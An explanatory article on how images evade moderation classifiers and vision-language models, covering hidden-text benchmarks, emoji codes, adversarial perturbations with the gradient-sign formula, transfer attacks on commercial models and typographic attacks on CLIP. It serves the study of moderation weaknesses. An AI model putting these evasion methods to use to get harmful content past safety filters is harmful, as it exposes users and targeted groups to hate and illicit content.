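A blurred picture is easiest to hide when viewers can take it for part of the sharp one. In one of the 2006 hybrids, the back of a blurred elephant runs along the horizon of the other picture, so nearby viewers take its edge for part of the landscape. In another, a blurred motorcycle looks like the shadow of a bicycle. Symmetrical or repeating patterns are hard to hide this way, because people group them into a shape even at close range. The two-layer texts of İncidelen and colleagues are also hybrids, with sharp letters covering a shaded layer of blurred ones. The models that failed on the shaded layer at full size read it almost perfectly in copies of 64 by 64 pixels.

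### How a generator fits a shape into a scene

In 2006, somebody had to find two pictures that went together, but an image generator can now draw a scene to fit the shape. Most such generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description such as "a forest in autumn". An additional network can also guide each step using a plain black-and-white picture, for example of a letter H, so that the scene has to fit both the description and the layout. Where the H is dark, the generator tends to draw things that can plausibly be dark in a forest, such as two trunks and a shaded branch between them.

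The best-known example shows well-dressed people in a busy street at night. Their clothes form the word OBEY, which becomes obvious from a distance. Every dark area is part of somebody's coat, and there is no blurred word underneath the scene. The edges of the letters are also the edges of objects, just as the elephant's back was also a horizon, but here the generator itself makes the edges line up.

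*Factorized Diffusion* (2024) stays closer to the original formula. At each step, its generator combines the low frequencies from its attempt at one description with the high frequencies from its attempt at another. The result is a true hybrid image, made without source photographs. The method also works with three descriptions in three frequency bands, although Oliva and colleagues had regarded putting more than two pictures in one frame as an open problem.

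The maker of such a picture must choose how strongly the shape influences the scene. The shape becomes unreadable if its influence is too weak, and the trees visibly bend into an H if it is too strong. Several systems let users adjust this strength, including *PTDiffusion* (2025), which blends a reference picture into a scene more or less discernibly. When Qu and colleagues varied the strength for a single message, a larger share of the pictures was readable at higher strengths, but beyond a certain point, more and more of these pictures revealed the message at first glance.

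Models also recognise more hidden shapes as the shapes get stronger, though not many more. For *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 50 outlines of everyday things and 50 four-letter strings, half of them real words, into 20 scenes each at three strengths, which gave 6,000 pictures. At the weakest strength, the shape may survive only as faint variations in brightness over large areas. Qwen2.5-VL 7B recognised 1.1 per cent of the outlines at the weakest strength, 5.5 per cent at the middle one and 12.3 per cent at the strongest. For the strings, the figures were 0.1, 0.7 and 6.9 per cent. These scores alone do not show how many of the faintest pictures a person could have read, and only pictures that people can read count as disguised images.

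### 1,860 scenes with a message

Qu and colleagues checked what people could see. Their 1,860 pictures combined each of 62 hateful messages (23 words or phrases and 39 symbols) with each of 30 scenes, such as a forest or a desert. The three annotators found a complete message in 1,571 of the pictures (84.5 per cent). They saw 1,031 of these messages at once and the other 540 only after the picture was blurred or shrunk.

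| | Seen at once | Seen only after blurring or shrinking | Not readable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 248 | 356 | 86 | 690 |
| Symbols | 783 | 184 | 203 | 1,170 |
| All | 1,031 | 540 | 289 | 1,860 |

The annotators agreed well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for words and 0.73 for symbols.

They recognised 81 per cent of the readable symbols at once but only 41 per cent of the readable words. The difference may have arisen because the researchers let the symbols shape their scenes more strongly than the words, so it does not show that words are easier to hide.

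### What six moderation classifiers caught

The researchers then gave the 1,571 readable scenes to six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial. The table shows the percentage of scenes each classifier flagged, next to its score on the same 62 messages shown plainly.

| Classifier | Plain words | Hidden words | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
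| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |

Q16, an open-source classifier, flagged 20.9 per cent of the hidden words and 24.5 per cent of the hidden symbols. No other classifier flagged more than 3.6 per cent of either.

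Even Q16's lead is smaller than it looks. The researchers made similar scenes with hidden digits, which no platform prohibits, and Q16 wrongly flagged 17 per cent of them, while the other five classifiers flagged at most 3 per cent. Q16 seems to flag a fair number of such pictures whatever they contain, so only about 4 to 8 percentage points of its score are evidence that it detected hateful messages in particular.

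SafeSearch and Microsoft's image moderation service flagged none of the 23 plain words, so their failure to flag the hidden ones is no better evidence about the effect of disguise than Omni's failure. Perhaps none of the three was built to judge writing in pictures. A platform could combine them with a text reader and a text filter, which might catch plain words, but the experiment did not test this.

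Microsoft's multimodal service provides a better test. It flagged 5 of the 23 plain words and 17 of the 39 plain symbols, but only about 3 of all 1,571 scenes. Q16 and the safety checker also lost most of their detections when the content was hidden, so hiding clearly reduced detection for all three. The control groups are small, though, and flagging one more or one fewer plain word changes a score by over four percentage points.

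### Nine VLMs and a question about hidden patterns

VLMs were much better at recognising the plain messages. Qu and colleagues asked nine of them, including Gemini 2, the newest, whether each picture contained anything hateful, offensive or inappropriate. They worded this direct question in three ways, two of which included an instruction to look for hidden patterns. They also tried a longer prompt with instructions to work step by step, as if blurring and shrinking the picture, before answering. The figures are again percentages of images flagged.

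| Model | Plain words | Hidden words, direct | Hidden words, step by step | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols, direct | Hidden symbols, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 89.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 89.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
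| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 0.5 | 10.2 | 43.6 | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| CogVLM | 34.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| CogVLM-2 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With the step-by-step prompt, LLaVA-Next had the best results, 10.2 per cent for hidden words and 9.0 per cent for hidden symbols. These scores probably mean very little, because LLaVA-Next also flagged 9 per cent of the harmless digit scenes and recognised fewer of the plain words than any other model. The same prompt lowered both scores for seven of the other eight models. It tells a model to imagine a blur, but the model's vision encoder still receives the sharp picture.

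GPT-4o's perfect score on the plain control messages was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the messages and had dropped every candidate it did not classify as hateful. The score therefore does not show how well GPT-4o identifies hateful material in general. The selection does help the comparison with the hidden versions, since GPT-4o had already identified every message as hateful when it was plain.

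Most of the pictures that the models missed contained words that people could see easily. Under the direct question, GPT-4o flagged 5.3 per cent of the scenes in which the annotators had seen a word at once, and 0.2 per cent of those in which they had needed a blurred or shrunken copy. Gemini 2 flagged 7.2 per cent and none, respectively. Because both models missed more than nine in ten of the words that people noticed immediately, whoever makes such a picture has to balance legibility against concealment only for human viewers.

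A verdict alone does not show whether a model saw the message, so the researchers also asked the models what was hidden in each picture and counted how often they identified it. They included 260 scenes with hidden digits. GPT-4o identified 5.6 per cent of the words, 6.5 per cent of the symbols and 7.4 per cent of the digits. Gemini 2 did best on digits, with 9.5 per cent. A model would have no cause to withhold a harmless digit, so the failure evidently occurs before any judgement about hate. Chen and Soydaner (2026), who reuse the dataset in *Now You See the Hate*, accordingly describe the problem as one of perceptual access.

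### Three ways to form the same word

CamHarmTI, the source of the seashell words in the previous section, compares three places to hide a word in a picture, one of which is the scene's shading. Li, Zhou and colleagues published it in December 2025 with over 4,500 posts, more than 1,500 for each place. A harmless post of the same design might put the unfinished sentence "My answer is" above a beach scene with the missing word NO hidden in one of these places.

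In object-formed text, such as those seashell words, the letters are made of objects in the scene, so anyone standing on the beach could read them. A description of shells that form a word is enough to generate the image.

Scene-formed text is made from parts of the scene itself. In one picture, a family sits on the beach, and their hair, clothes and picnic mats together form the letters N and O. The generator receives the shape of the word along with the description, as in the forest example above. The researchers kept only pictures in which recognisable parts of the scene make up the letters.

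Software adds brightness text to a finished picture. After the generator draws an ordinary beach, for example, the software slightly and smoothly darkens the area inside the letters, leaving every object in place. Unlike a hybrid image, the picture keeps its original broad light and dark, so shadows in the scene can make the word harder to read.

The four people who knew about the hidden words each examined 100 pictures of every type. They read nearly all of the words, but the twelve models did not. The table shows the percentage of words that people and five of the models read, along with the models' scores for the same kind of word in black on white.

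| Reader | Plain text | Object-formed | Scene-formed | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (told to look) | – | 97.0 | 95.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 90.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 84.4 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100 | 73.7 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 76.3 | 54.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The twelve models scored from 29 to 91 per cent on object-formed text, from about 2 to 9 per cent on brightness text, and from 0 to 2.1 per cent on scene-formed text. The paper's abstract lists 2.1 per cent as GPT-4o's score, but its table lists that score for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

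People read the three types about equally well, with scores within three points of each other. Badly drawn letters therefore can't explain the gap of some 90 points between GPT-4o's scores for object-formed and scene-formed words. The gap must have to do with how the picture forms the word. The outlines of shells on sand follow the strokes of the letters and separate them from an empty background. In the beach scene, each outline also belongs to a person or a mat, and only their arrangement forms the word.

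The exact figures should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, each model was tested on its own selection of posts, because the researchers kept only sentences that the model judged harmful when complete and harmless with the gap. Comparisons between types of text within one model are fairly reliable, but comparisons between models are less so, and the difference between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent amounts to very few pictures. Second, the researchers screened the pictures with a score that favoured text which OCR software found more easily in a shrunken copy than in the original. The near-zero results therefore apply to well-hidden words, and a random batch from the same generator might include more that a model can read. Tu and colleagues nevertheless found a similar gap on a different collection, which had single characters and short strings hidden in scenes. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro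 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 3 to 5 per cent of these, while people read 99 per cent.

Verdicts on the whole post were an even poorer guide to whether a model had read the hidden word here than with object-formed words. LLaVA-1.5 13B read 0.4 per cent of the scene-formed words but judged 38.9 per cent of those posts harmful. Something other than the word must have prompted almost all of these verdicts, perhaps the unfinished sentence. Grok 4 read slightly more of the words, 1.0 per cent, and judged 6.3 per cent of the posts harmful. The verdicts alone would therefore make LLaVA, the older and weaker model, look far better at detecting this disguise.

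### People who did not know that text was hidden

Li, Zhou and colleagues did not tell 114 of the participants about hidden text. These people judged whether six posts, two of each type, were harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Type of text | On phones (97 people) | On desktop computers (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Object-formed | 70.5 | 67.9 |
| Scene-formed | 71.4 | 64.4 |
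| Brightness | 89.3 | 68.2 |

Most people reached the right verdict on every type, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could hardly read the scene-formed words. About three in ten of people's judgements of the scene-formed posts were still wrong, whereas another group, who knew about the hidden words, read 96 per cent of them. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a warning helps, but the two groups had different tasks, and a person can read a word without considering the post harmful.

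The test probably overstates what an unsuspecting user would notice. An unfinished sentence prompts readers to search the picture for its ending, as the researchers intended. All six posts were also harmful, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100 per cent. Including a few harmless posts with similar gaps would have shown how often people raise false alarms.

The 21-point advantage of phones for brightness text is consistent with the effect of viewing distance, since a smaller picture packs its distracting detail into more cycles per degree. But the result comes from two posts and 17 desktop users, who may have differed from the phone users in other ways. Showing the same people the same pictures at several sizes would separate the effect of size from differences between viewers.

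## When the model reads the message but misses its meaning

A model can approve a prohibited picture because it did not recognise the message (a perception failure) or because it recognised the message but judged it acceptable (an interpretation failure). Suppose a picture shows a two-line poem about a summer evening, and the first letters of the lines spell NO. A model that reports only a decorative border has not perceived the text, while one that copies out both lines and comments on the weather has perceived every letter without noticing that the initials spell NO.

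Two classifiers can have the same attack success rate for different reasons. For example, each might let through 90 of 100 disguised images. If one can copy out the hidden text in only 2 images, it needs better vision. Better vision would hardly help the other if it can copy out the text in 80, because it mostly fails to recognize what is wrong with the messages it reads.

A transcription test separates the two. The model first writes down all the text it finds and then gives its verdict. If E is the percentage of images whose text it extracted and A is the percentage it passed, then at least

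E + A − 100

per cent of the images were both read and passed. For the classifier that read 80 images and passed 90, that is at least 70. The classifier that read 2 can have misjudged at most 2 messages after reading them.

### Nine disguises in SmuggleBench

Li and colleagues built this test into SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images they published in April 2026. To find out which disguises people use, they collected about a million candidate images from the web, used software to group similar ones, and asked experts to merge the hundreds of resulting groups into nine kinds. Software generated the images for two kinds, low-contrast text and illusions, which are scenes containing text that people can read by squinting. Images of the other seven kinds came from online communities that try to evade moderation. Three annotators checked every image, and an image stayed in the set only if at least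 two agreed on its message.

The researchers expected six of the kinds to cause perception failures. The other three leave the text legible but hide its meaning. Dense text buries the message in irrelevant writing, camouflage makes it look like part of an everyday object such as a stamp or a receipt, and visual puzzles split it across parts of the picture. The table shows, for each model, the percentage of images it passed as safe and the percentage whose text it extracted.

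| Disguise | Images | GPT-5 passed | GPT-5 extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro passed | Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 200 | 98.0 | 18.2 | 80.0 | 40.2 |
| Partly covered text | 200 | 98.9 | 9.7 | 82.9 | 22.7 |
| Low contrast | 200 | 99.5 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Handwriting | 200 | 95.4 | 15.8 | 60.8 | 44.4 |
| Artistic or distorted letters | 200 | 100 | 11.1 | 91.0 | 21.1 |
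| Generated illusions | 400 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 1.8 |
| Dense text | 100 | 98.0 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 62.6 |
| Camouflage | 100 | 99.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 72.0 |
| Visual puzzles | 100 | 99.0 | 35.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 passed almost all the pictures, whether or not it could read the text. It extracted the text from 0.3 per cent of the illusions and 58 per cent of the camouflaged pictures, yet its pass rates for the two kinds differ by half a percentage point. The pass rates alone would therefore suggest that GPT-5 has the same problem with both.

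Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the interpretation failure most clearly. Across the three meaning-based kinds, it extracted on average 64.2 per cent of the texts and passed 83.7 per cent of the images. It flagged the other 16.3 per cent, so it must have read and passed at least 47.9 per cent of the images.

That minimum depends on the extraction rate, which can overcount short English messages because long transcripts often contain the right letters by accident. The figures for dense text are therefore probably too high. The benchmark also includes Chinese messages, which rarely match by accident, but the published scores do not separate the languages. The figure for camouflage, at least 59 of 100 messages read and passed, is more convincing because a stamp or a receipt holds less text.

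The summer poem shows another weakness of the extraction rate. A model that copies out both lines has produced an N and an O, so it counts as having extracted the word, although it may never have put the two letters together. Li and colleagues give a poem of this type as an example of a reasoning failure, but it could equally be a failure to perceive a word that runs down the page. The extraction rate cannot distinguish the two, but asking the model what the first letters spell probably could.

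A low extraction rate can also mislead, because a model can correctly flag an image without fully extracting its message. In a broader test on about a tenth of the images, Grok 4 flagged roughly three in ten of the camouflaged messages and of the puzzles, although it fully extracted none of them. It may have recognised part of a message or declined to repeat it. This evidence comes from only about six pictures. GPT-5's low extraction rate on the illusions is not misleading in this way, because the model also called nearly all of them safe.

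The broader test includes 27 models, Gemini 3 Pro among them. Claude Opus 4.5 let through the fewest images, 82.4 per cent. Qwen3-VL variants that reason at length before answering did no better than the ordinary variants on the meaning-based kinds. They let through more of these images in three of four model sizes, but with about 30 images per model, this is weak evidence that extra reasoning hurts.

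### Whether every pass is a failure

Unlike Qu and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not show the models plain versions of their messages. The pass rates therefore don't rule out that GPT-5 considered many of the messages acceptable in any form.

The 1,700 harmless pictures cannot fill this gap, because they show whether a model flags too much and the worry here is that it flags too little. A program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on them and have an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

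The harmless images help to interpret the flags. Qwen3-VL-235B flagged 9.6 per cent of the disguised images and 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones, so its flags reflect something about the content. Li and colleagues used the harmless images to measure the side effects of possible remedies, and they report results for only two Qwen models. GPT-5 flagged 1.4 per cent of the disguised images, but the paper gives no rate for harmless ones. If GPT-5 flags those about as often as Qwen3-VL-235B does, its few correct verdicts are no evidence that it detected anything.

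The instructions also leave some room for disagreement. The models were told to focus on hate speech, pornography, violence and "malicious redirection", which means luring users to another site. A platform may have good reason to ban a contact address on a fake receipt, but the receipt alone gives a model little evidence that the address is malicious.

These objections apply much less to the illusions. A model that extracts one text in 400 is failing to perceive the text, however it would classify the messages. The low-contrast results deserve more caution, even though the extraction rates are almost as low, because the paper's appendix describes the embedded text as imperceptible. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people can read it.

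### Pizza for a vaccine

When a model misjudges an emoji code, the failure is almost entirely one of interpretation, because a code, unlike an emoji mosaic, has no larger shape to miss. Popular Science's *AI moderators can’t keep up with vaccine disinformation’s newest language* describes Facebook groups whose members wrote that they had "eaten the cake" when they meant they had been vaccinated against Covid-19. They counted doses in slices and added emojis of pizza, cupcakes and fruit. A model can recognise the pizza, and so everything in the picture, and still miss the meaning the group has agreed to give it.

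Most people don't know what the emoji means either, so these posts are codes and not disguised images in the sense used here. Whether the emoji is typed or drawn also matters less, because the system can identify a pizza either way but lacks information about the people who use it.

Some emoji messages take less inside knowledge to understand. *Tackling online hate speech one emoji at a time* (Kirk, 2021) reported on 3,930 test cases that Oxford researchers had written to check whether moderation systems could detect hate expressed with emojis. Existing systems, including Google's widely used Perspective API, made serious errors, and they performed considerably worse when an emoji replaced the corresponding word. According to Kirk, this was because language models have to learn from examples what each emoji means in context. Retraining a model on just 2,000 examples made it catch more hate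 and wrongly flag fewer harmless posts, and Kirk concluded that the task was not fundamentally difficult.

Later models support that conclusion up to a point. In the 2025 test with typed emojis described in the first section, GPT-4o usually recognised the harmful intent. But those emojis were related to the words they replaced, so the model could often work out the request from general knowledge. General knowledge doesn't link a pizza to a vaccine, and a group whose code becomes known can switch to another food the same day. Retraining can teach a model only the codes already in its examples.

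### Two posts with a monkey emoji

The Oversight Board's decision *Emojis Targeting Black People* (February 2026) shows this problem in two posts from May 2025 on Facebook and Instagram. The Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns both platforms.

The Brazilian post shows a film scene in which two characters, captioned as the football clubs Barcelona and Real Madrid, argue over who owns a monkey. The post also includes a monkey emoji and text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. To understand the insult, a reader has to know that such clubs recruit Brazilian players, many of whom are Black, and that racist fans compare Black players to monkeys. Each element is easy to recognise, and none is hateful alone. In the other post, a comment under an Irish video about a racist incident, the writer used monkey emojis for Black people and looked forward to "glorious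 fun" with them in the street.

Meta's software flagged both posts as possible violations. A classifier then classified the Brazilian post as acceptable, which is an interpretation failure. In the Irish case, it could not confidently identify the language, which was English, and took no action. Human reviewers also left both posts up when users appealed, so even people who know what a monkey emoji can mean may reach the wrong verdict. Meta removed the posts only after the Board took up the cases.

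The Board told Meta to audit its training data regularly and to include new hateful uses of emojis in all languages. Kirk had recommended something similar in 2021, and the decision quotes Kirk's explanation of why models need such examples. Meta told the Board that large language models now provide a second review, mainly of content already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals, but it would not have caught the Brazilian post, because the classifier had cleared it.

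### The same emoji in innocent posts

The Board also looked at the 150 public posts with a monkey emoji that drew the most engagement over a year. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. Among posts discussing Black people, some used the emoji to dehumanise them and others used it to condemn racism. Some users who appeared to be Black jokingly applied it to themselves. Popular posts are not a representative sample, so the overall share of hateful uses is unknown. Banning the emoji would still remove many harmless posts.

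When a common symbol is rarely abused, even a good detector can flag mostly innocent posts. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 posts with a snowflake emoji offers drugs, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these offers but wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of the other posts. In a million posts, it would flag 900 offers and 14,985 innocent posts about skiing, Christmas and the weather, so about 94 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

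Context makes a message's meaning easier to judge. The Board found that many football posts with the monkey emoji were dehumanising, so the emoji together with a player's name is much stronger evidence of abuse than the emoji alone. But moderators often lack that context. Katie Harbath, formerly a head of public policy at Facebook, told Popular Science that they may see only a single post or message. She also warned that broadening what a classifier looks for produces more false positives, and that users would respond to an emoji ban by returning to coded words.

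Meta told the magazine that attempts to evade detection show that its enforcement works. They may show that it catches plain wording, but not that it catches the codes. A better reason for calm is that outsiders don't understand a code, so it is a poor way to recruit them. This applies more to vaccine rumours than to drug sales, where the buyer already knows the code, or to racist abuse, where the target understands it. A study of English football that the Oversight Board cites found that more than 3,000 tweets sent to players in 2020 were explicitly abusive. Of these, 56 per cent were racist, and 29 per cent of the racist ones took the form of emojis.

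### The dispute over policing emojis

In April 2026 the official account Digital EU announced on X that some platforms were detecting emojis used as code for drug sales. The post advertised the first European report on systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the Union to assess and reduce such risks. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, had published the report in cooperation with the European Commission on 18 November 2025. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, from the Polish regulator UKE, describes the same passage on emojis.

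Press accounts went further than the report. The Hungarian site Origo said the report warned about pill, snowflake and leaf emojis. But the Czech site SMARTmania's *Evropská unie chce regulovat používání smajlíků* took its drug examples, which include a snowflake and a brown heart, from a picture in the Digital EU post. The sentence it quotes from the report names no emoji and mentions only that some platforms had measures to detect emojis used as code for illegal activities such as drug sales. In Spain, El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026) presented such detection as a new EU requirement.

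Critics saw the plan as censorship. PJ Media (2026) called child protection an eternal excuse for trampling on civil liberties, and the Irish site Gript wrote of a crackdown on emojis. Origo reported that many users found the plan "Orwellian" and that one asked whether sending a pill emoji now made them a criminal.

The second report, which the European Board for Digital Services (2026) published on 1 July, responds to part of this criticism. It again mentions emojis and slang as ways to sell restricted goods covertly, but states that nothing in it is guidance on how to comply with the law. It lists measures without recommending any of them as good practice. It also treats excessive moderation as a risk in its own right, because automated systems can misread context and remove lawful posts. The Act rules out a general duty to monitor users, and platforms must give reasons to people whose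 posts they remove, who can then appeal.

The EU has not banned emojis or ordered platforms to detect them, despite claims that it has. The fear that platforms will remove too much is more reasonable. The law requires large platforms to reduce the risks they identify, and a company that expects more trouble for missing a drug offer than for deleting a skiing photo has an incentive to delete too much. Appeals help only the users who file them. The report's passage on false positives gives no rate, so readers can't judge from it how often platforms delete harmless posts.

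The monkey emoji cases are evidence of the opposite error. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but both stayed online. Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers prioritize removing explicit violations, to limit wrongful takedowns, which makes implicit insults like these easier to miss. The Board held that removing both was proportionate because their meaning was clear in context and a warning label would not have protected the people they targeted. For more ambiguous posts, it encouraged Meta to explore milder measures, such as letting users correct a post themselves.

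## Invisible noise, pasted labels and files that display differently

The visible emojis in a mosaic and the visible shadows in a squint text conceal the message. Someone can also make a classifier misjudge a picture of a cat without concealing the cat, by changing the exact pixel values, adding a label beside it, or making the file display differently in different programs. People still recognise the cat in each case, but the classifier errs for different reasons, which need different remedies.

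### A small change to every pixel

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values, computed to alter a model's output while people notice little or nothing. An altered photo of a cat still looks like an ordinary photo of a cat to a person, perhaps with faint grain. Experiments suggest that such changes can slightly sway people's judgements too. The maker must know how the model's output responds to each pixel, or have another model that responds similarly.

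Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known formula:

x' = x + ε sign(∇L)

- x is the original image, a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x' is the altered image.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct class.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
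- sign keeps only the direction of each of these numbers: +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.
- ε is the size of the change to each pixel.

The formula brightens a pixel if that makes the answer worse, and darkens it if darkening does.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. Take a greyscale photo of a cat, 100 by 100 pixels, and a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the 10,000 results and adds a constant. A negative total means "cat" and a positive one means "dog". The photo scores −0.4, so the classifier is right. For a cat, the loss rises with the score, so the gradient at each pixel has the same sign as the weight. Brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights therefore always raises the score. If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and n is the number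 of pixels, the score rises by

ε × m × n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

The photo now scores +0.6, and the classifier labels it "dog". No pixel has changed by more than 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. With four times as many pixels and the same average weight, the score would move by 4.0, and each pixel would still change by 0.01.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical change in the score is then ε × m × √n, or 0.01, and it would have to be 40 times larger for the photo to no longer be classified as a cat.

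Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They used an ε of 0.25, much larger than in the example above, but people could still read the digits easily. The pattern of changes looked nothing like a 3 or a 7. On a photograph, a change as small as the smallest step an image file stores altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network of the time.

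The sum shows how thousands of tiny changes can have a large effect, but it is at best part of the reason trained networks are so sensitive to them. GoogLeNet and today's models are not linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the same sum to explain their errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following the straight path from a picture to its perturbed version. The networks behaved less linearly along that path than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the argument.

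### Noise that carries over to other models

Outsiders cannot compute the gradient of a commercial model because they do not have its weights. Instead, they can compute a perturbation on open models and try the result on the commercial one. A perturbation that works there too is said to transfer. Researchers knew by 2014 that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same perturbed pictures.

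A likely reason is that models trained on similar material come to organise pictures in similar ways. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, fed 1,000 captioned pictures to two open vision encoders and two VLMs and compared the vectors in their last five layers. Their measure was centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's vector for a picture, and the same row of Y is the other model's vector for that picture, with each model's average vector subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two models' arrangements of the pictures differ only by rotation and overall scale, even if no individual number matches. The late layers of the open encoders and the VLMs arranged the pictures similarly, and some of the closest matches came before the final layer. If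 two models both keep cats in one region and lorries in another, a perturbation that moves a cat towards the lorries in one model has a good chance of doing the same in the other.

An attack designed around this similarity succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on average against ten commercial models, compared with 36.2 and 44.0 per cent for two earlier methods that used the same open encoders. These results support the explanation only indirectly, because the new method differed from the old ones in several ways and outsiders cannot inspect the layers of commercial models.

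*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reports a more detailed measurement. The researchers took 100 random pairs of photos and altered the first photo of each pair so that a model would describe the second. In one example, a model described a scene with a duck as rusty metal lying partly under water. The researchers made the pictures without querying the three commercial models. They set ε to 16/255, or about 0.063, which is six times the value in the cat example. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met each test.

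| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description similar to the target's (0.3 or more) | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| At least one of three target keywords | 88 | 81 | 73 |
| At least two keywords | 35 | 26 | 24 |
| All three keywords | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The success rates in the first row depend on a low threshold, a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who checked 300 of the results agreed with the automatic scoring 94 per cent of the time, so the scoring seems to apply that threshold reliably. The keyword counts suggest that most descriptions were only loosely related to the target photo. That may be enough for an evader, because a prohibited picture gets past a filter once the model stops reporting the prohibited content, whatever it reports instead. The experiment did not measure this, though Nie and colleagues report that their perturbations got unsafe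 images through content moderation.

With only 100 pictures per model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's 64 per cent runs from about 54 to 73. Letting Claude reason at length before answering gave 60 per cent, which is no clear improvement.

Success rates also vary widely between tests. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran an older method for comparison, and it succeeded on 96 per cent of the pictures with GPT-5 but only 9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing with that method alone would have made Claude seem nearly immune. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the same method succeeded more often with Claude 4.6 (42.8 per cent) than with GPT-5.4 (29.1 per cent). GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, which may account for part of the difference, but the Claude models appear to be of the same generation. *DecisionRobust* (2026) used a perturbation half as strong, computed on three open models,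 and found that it transferred unevenly to others. On a set of geometry questions, it fooled none of the four other models in the main results.

Developers can make encoders less sensitive to tiny changes by including perturbed pictures in their training. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), VLMs with such encoders were 10 to 12 per cent more accurate under transferred perturbations than their closest rivals. This training has no obvious benefit for an H made of smileys, because the H is a large pattern that the encoder needs to detect, not a tiny change.

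### An apple labelled "iPod"

A pasted label is a word or small picture, placed on or next to an object, that makes a model more likely to answer with what the label says or shows. A person can see both the object and the label, and the model's input contains both. The maker only has to guess which word or symbol will have an effect and doesn't need to compute a gradient.

In the best-known example, from March 2021, OpenAI researchers put a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, it gave this answer higher confidence than it had given the right one. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a dog misclassified as a pizza in the same way. OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and said they require "no more technology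 than pen and paper".

Goh, Olah and colleagues came across the effect while studying single units inside CLIP for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit responded to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and a few dollar signs across a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. A unit that responds to both a thing and its name is useful for matching pictures with captions, but it can also lead CLIP to mistake the written name for the thing itself.

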